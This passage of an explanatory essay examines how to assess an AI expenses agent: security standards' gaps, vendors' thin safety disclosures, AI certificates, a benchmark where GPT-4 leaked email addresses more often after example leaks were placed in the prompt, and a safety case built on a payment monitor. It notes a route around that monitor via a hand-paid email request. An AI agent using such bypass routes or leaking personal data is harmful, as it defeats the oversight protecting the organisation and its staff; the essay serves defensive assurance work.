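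*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, similarly concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. For example, multi-factor login reduced the risk of break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. But in a study of whole organisations by the insurance broker Marsh, multi-factor login was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the 11 controls tested. Organisations may be losing some of the benefit by applying it inconsistently. The expenses office could make the same mistake by putting its monitor on the main payment route but not on the refund route.

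The often-quoted figure that Cyber Essentials controls deal with about 99% of vulnerabilities comes from an exercise with four imaginary companies and a random sample of known flaws. According to the review, the figure doesn't measure real protection, partly because the exercise assumed prompt updates and real attackers don't pick flaws at random.

### Problems that remain under full compliance

In the studies of outcomes, some organisations may not have followed the rules they claimed to follow. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by assuming perfect compliance. Six researchers divided up three American standards, on tax data, credit cards and the electricity grid, and read each one line by line, looking for ways an organisation could comply fully and still be insecure.

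Stevens and colleagues found 148 problems in the security standards they examined. Four experts who work with the standards checked 49 of them, confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use a standard as a literal checklist, which weakens the objection that nobody is supposed to do so. The paper also cites the American retailer Target, which auditors certified under the credit-card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach.

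Some of the problems would matter for agents. The tax standard limits people's access to data to what they need to know, but sets no such limit for machines. AC-6 doesn't have this gap. The tax standard also requires a review of the access policy after any "significant change" without defining one. If the expenses office had to retest its agent after a significant change, it could decide that a new model version didn't count, and an assessor would have no definition to cite against that decision.

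The count of 148 doesn't measure how many breaches these problems cause, and the researchers' judgements of risk are partly subjective. Organisations can also do more than a standard requires. New York City's cyber security staff rejected two of the findings because the city's normal practice already went further than the tax standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) later examined how organisations add their own measures to fill such gaps.

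### What developers disclose about their agents

No comparable study of outcomes seems to exist for agents, and a buyer can't easily find out how vendors have tested them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information, as of 31 December 2025, on 30 widely used agents, from chat assistants that can use tools to programs that automate office work.

| Public information | Agents (of 30) |
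|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as on the underlying model | 4 |

The first two rows must overlap, so at least 20 of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard but no published safety results. Developers of office-automation agents, the kind an expenses department would most likely buy, disclosed the least. Information was missing from 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

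HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for sales and customer service, is typical of this group. HubSpot lists several compliance certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or results.

Missing information doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The index relies on what companies publish, and only four of the 30 responded to the draft entries with substantive comments. Some have probably published more since. But an assessor can't use private results. Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website.

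The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a complaint that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model. Concentrating on the model is a poor substitute for testing the agent, given how much Qu and colleagues' results varied by framework. Neither the vendor nor the expenses office can test everything alone, because the vendor can't anticipate every use of its agent and the office can't inspect the model.

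### What an AI certificate attests

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* says an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, including procedures for assessing the impact of its AI systems and for reviewing and improving its work. The expenses office could assess the agent's impact, name the finance director as its owner, review it every year and earn the certificate even if the agent still accepted forged receipts.

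Such a certificate still has some value. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, the weakness was in who decides and who gets told, which a management system is meant to settle. But good management doesn't guarantee that specific safeguards are in place. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. In this small sample, 42% said they met only some of the five basic sets of technical controls, even though all had passed an audit of how they manage security.

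AIUC-1, published in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to testing the agent. It is modelled on SOC 2, a type of report in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls. AIUC-1's controls cover six areas, including data and privacy, and certification involves technical tests as well as an audit. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, AIUC-1 still mainly examines whether the organisation's safeguards exist and operate, and the technical tests provide the evidence about the system itself.

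One AIUC-1 control, for example, requires organisations to prevent leaks of personal data. Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, shows how it would grade that risk, using published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model had email addresses in its input and then received requests to reveal them:

- With no example of a leak in the prompt, it revealed the addresses in 0% of trials.
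- After one example, it revealed them in 51%.
- After three examples, it revealed them in 84%.

An auditor who ran only the first test would report a clean result. Eticas grades by the worst result instead of the average, and gives the model an E, its lowest grade. Grading by the worst result seems right for a system that attackers will probe, although Eticas describes its thresholds as a first attempt. A certificate would be much less useful to the expenses office if it gave only the grade and left out the three tests behind it.

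Few audit frameworks deal with agents directly. Eticas checked 18 laws, standards and research catalogs for entries that closely matched its own list of AI risks. It found at least one close match for bias in 12 of them and for security in 11. Only five had one for risks specific to agents: AIUC-1, OWASP's list of agent risks, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents, and two research catalogs. The EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had weaker matches for agent risks, and the other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001, had none.

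These figures measure shared topics, so a single sentence in a framework could be enough for a close match. Eticas also benefits commercially if buyers think existing standards fall short. SP 800-53, whose controls can apply to agents without naming them, was not among the 18. The comparison is stronger evidence that certificates seldom cover behavior specific to agents, such as choosing their own steps, than that no controls apply to agents.

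### A safety case for the expenses agent

A certificate combines many findings into one result, which makes it hard to see what each finding supports. Engineers in some dangerous industries write a safety case instead. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

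The expenses office might want to show that its agent is acceptably safe to pay staff claims for the next six months. It could divide that into three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than $500 on one claim, or $2,000 in a day | The access settings, the monitor's code, and a failed attempt to pay $700 with the agent's login | A route to the bank that avoids the monitor, such as an email asking a clerk to pay by hand |
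| It seldom pays wrongly within those limits | 300 varied practice claims with no wrong payment, and a red team's results | A new model version, or a kind of receipt missing from the practice claims |
| The office soon notices repeated errors | A clerk's check of 50 payments, picked at random, out of about 250 a week | Forgeries that the clerk can't recognise |

Catalog controls supply most of the evidence for the first claim, and behavioural tests supply most of it for the second. A run of 300 practice claims without an error is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, or about ten wrong payments a month. The limit from the first claim caps the cost of those ten payments at $5,000, so establishing that figure takes both kinds of evidence.

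The office can learn little about a determined forger from the practice claims, so it needs the third claim. If an employee gets one forged $480 receipt past the agent every week, each has a one in five chance of being in the clerk's sample. On average, the first forgery the clerk samples would be the fifth, by which time the office would have lost $2,400. The finance director, not an assessor, has to decide whether such losses are acceptable.

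This layout also shows what the office must redo after a change, which a checklist with a tick beside every control would not. After a model update, the office must repeat the 300 practice claims, but the evidence for the payment limit is still valid.

The main objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias, and thinks engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated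 the work as paperwork.

Defenders of safety cases reply that checklists are open to the same bias. An assessor who expects a supplier to pass can tick boxes just as carelessly, and a written argument at least states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more focused on risk. Many engineers also record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and require whoever wrote the case to answer each one. The last column of the office's table begins such a list.

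The reply is convincing only if somebody really tries to break the argument. Stevens and colleagues offer some evidence that such hostile reading works, since the experts rejected only three of the 49 problems they checked. But critics can raise only the objections they think of, and the office's own staff may be reluctant to embarrass the director who bought the agent. She could ask an outside auditor to write the opposite case, that the agent will lose the company $10,000 within six months, and read both arguments before she approves the agent.
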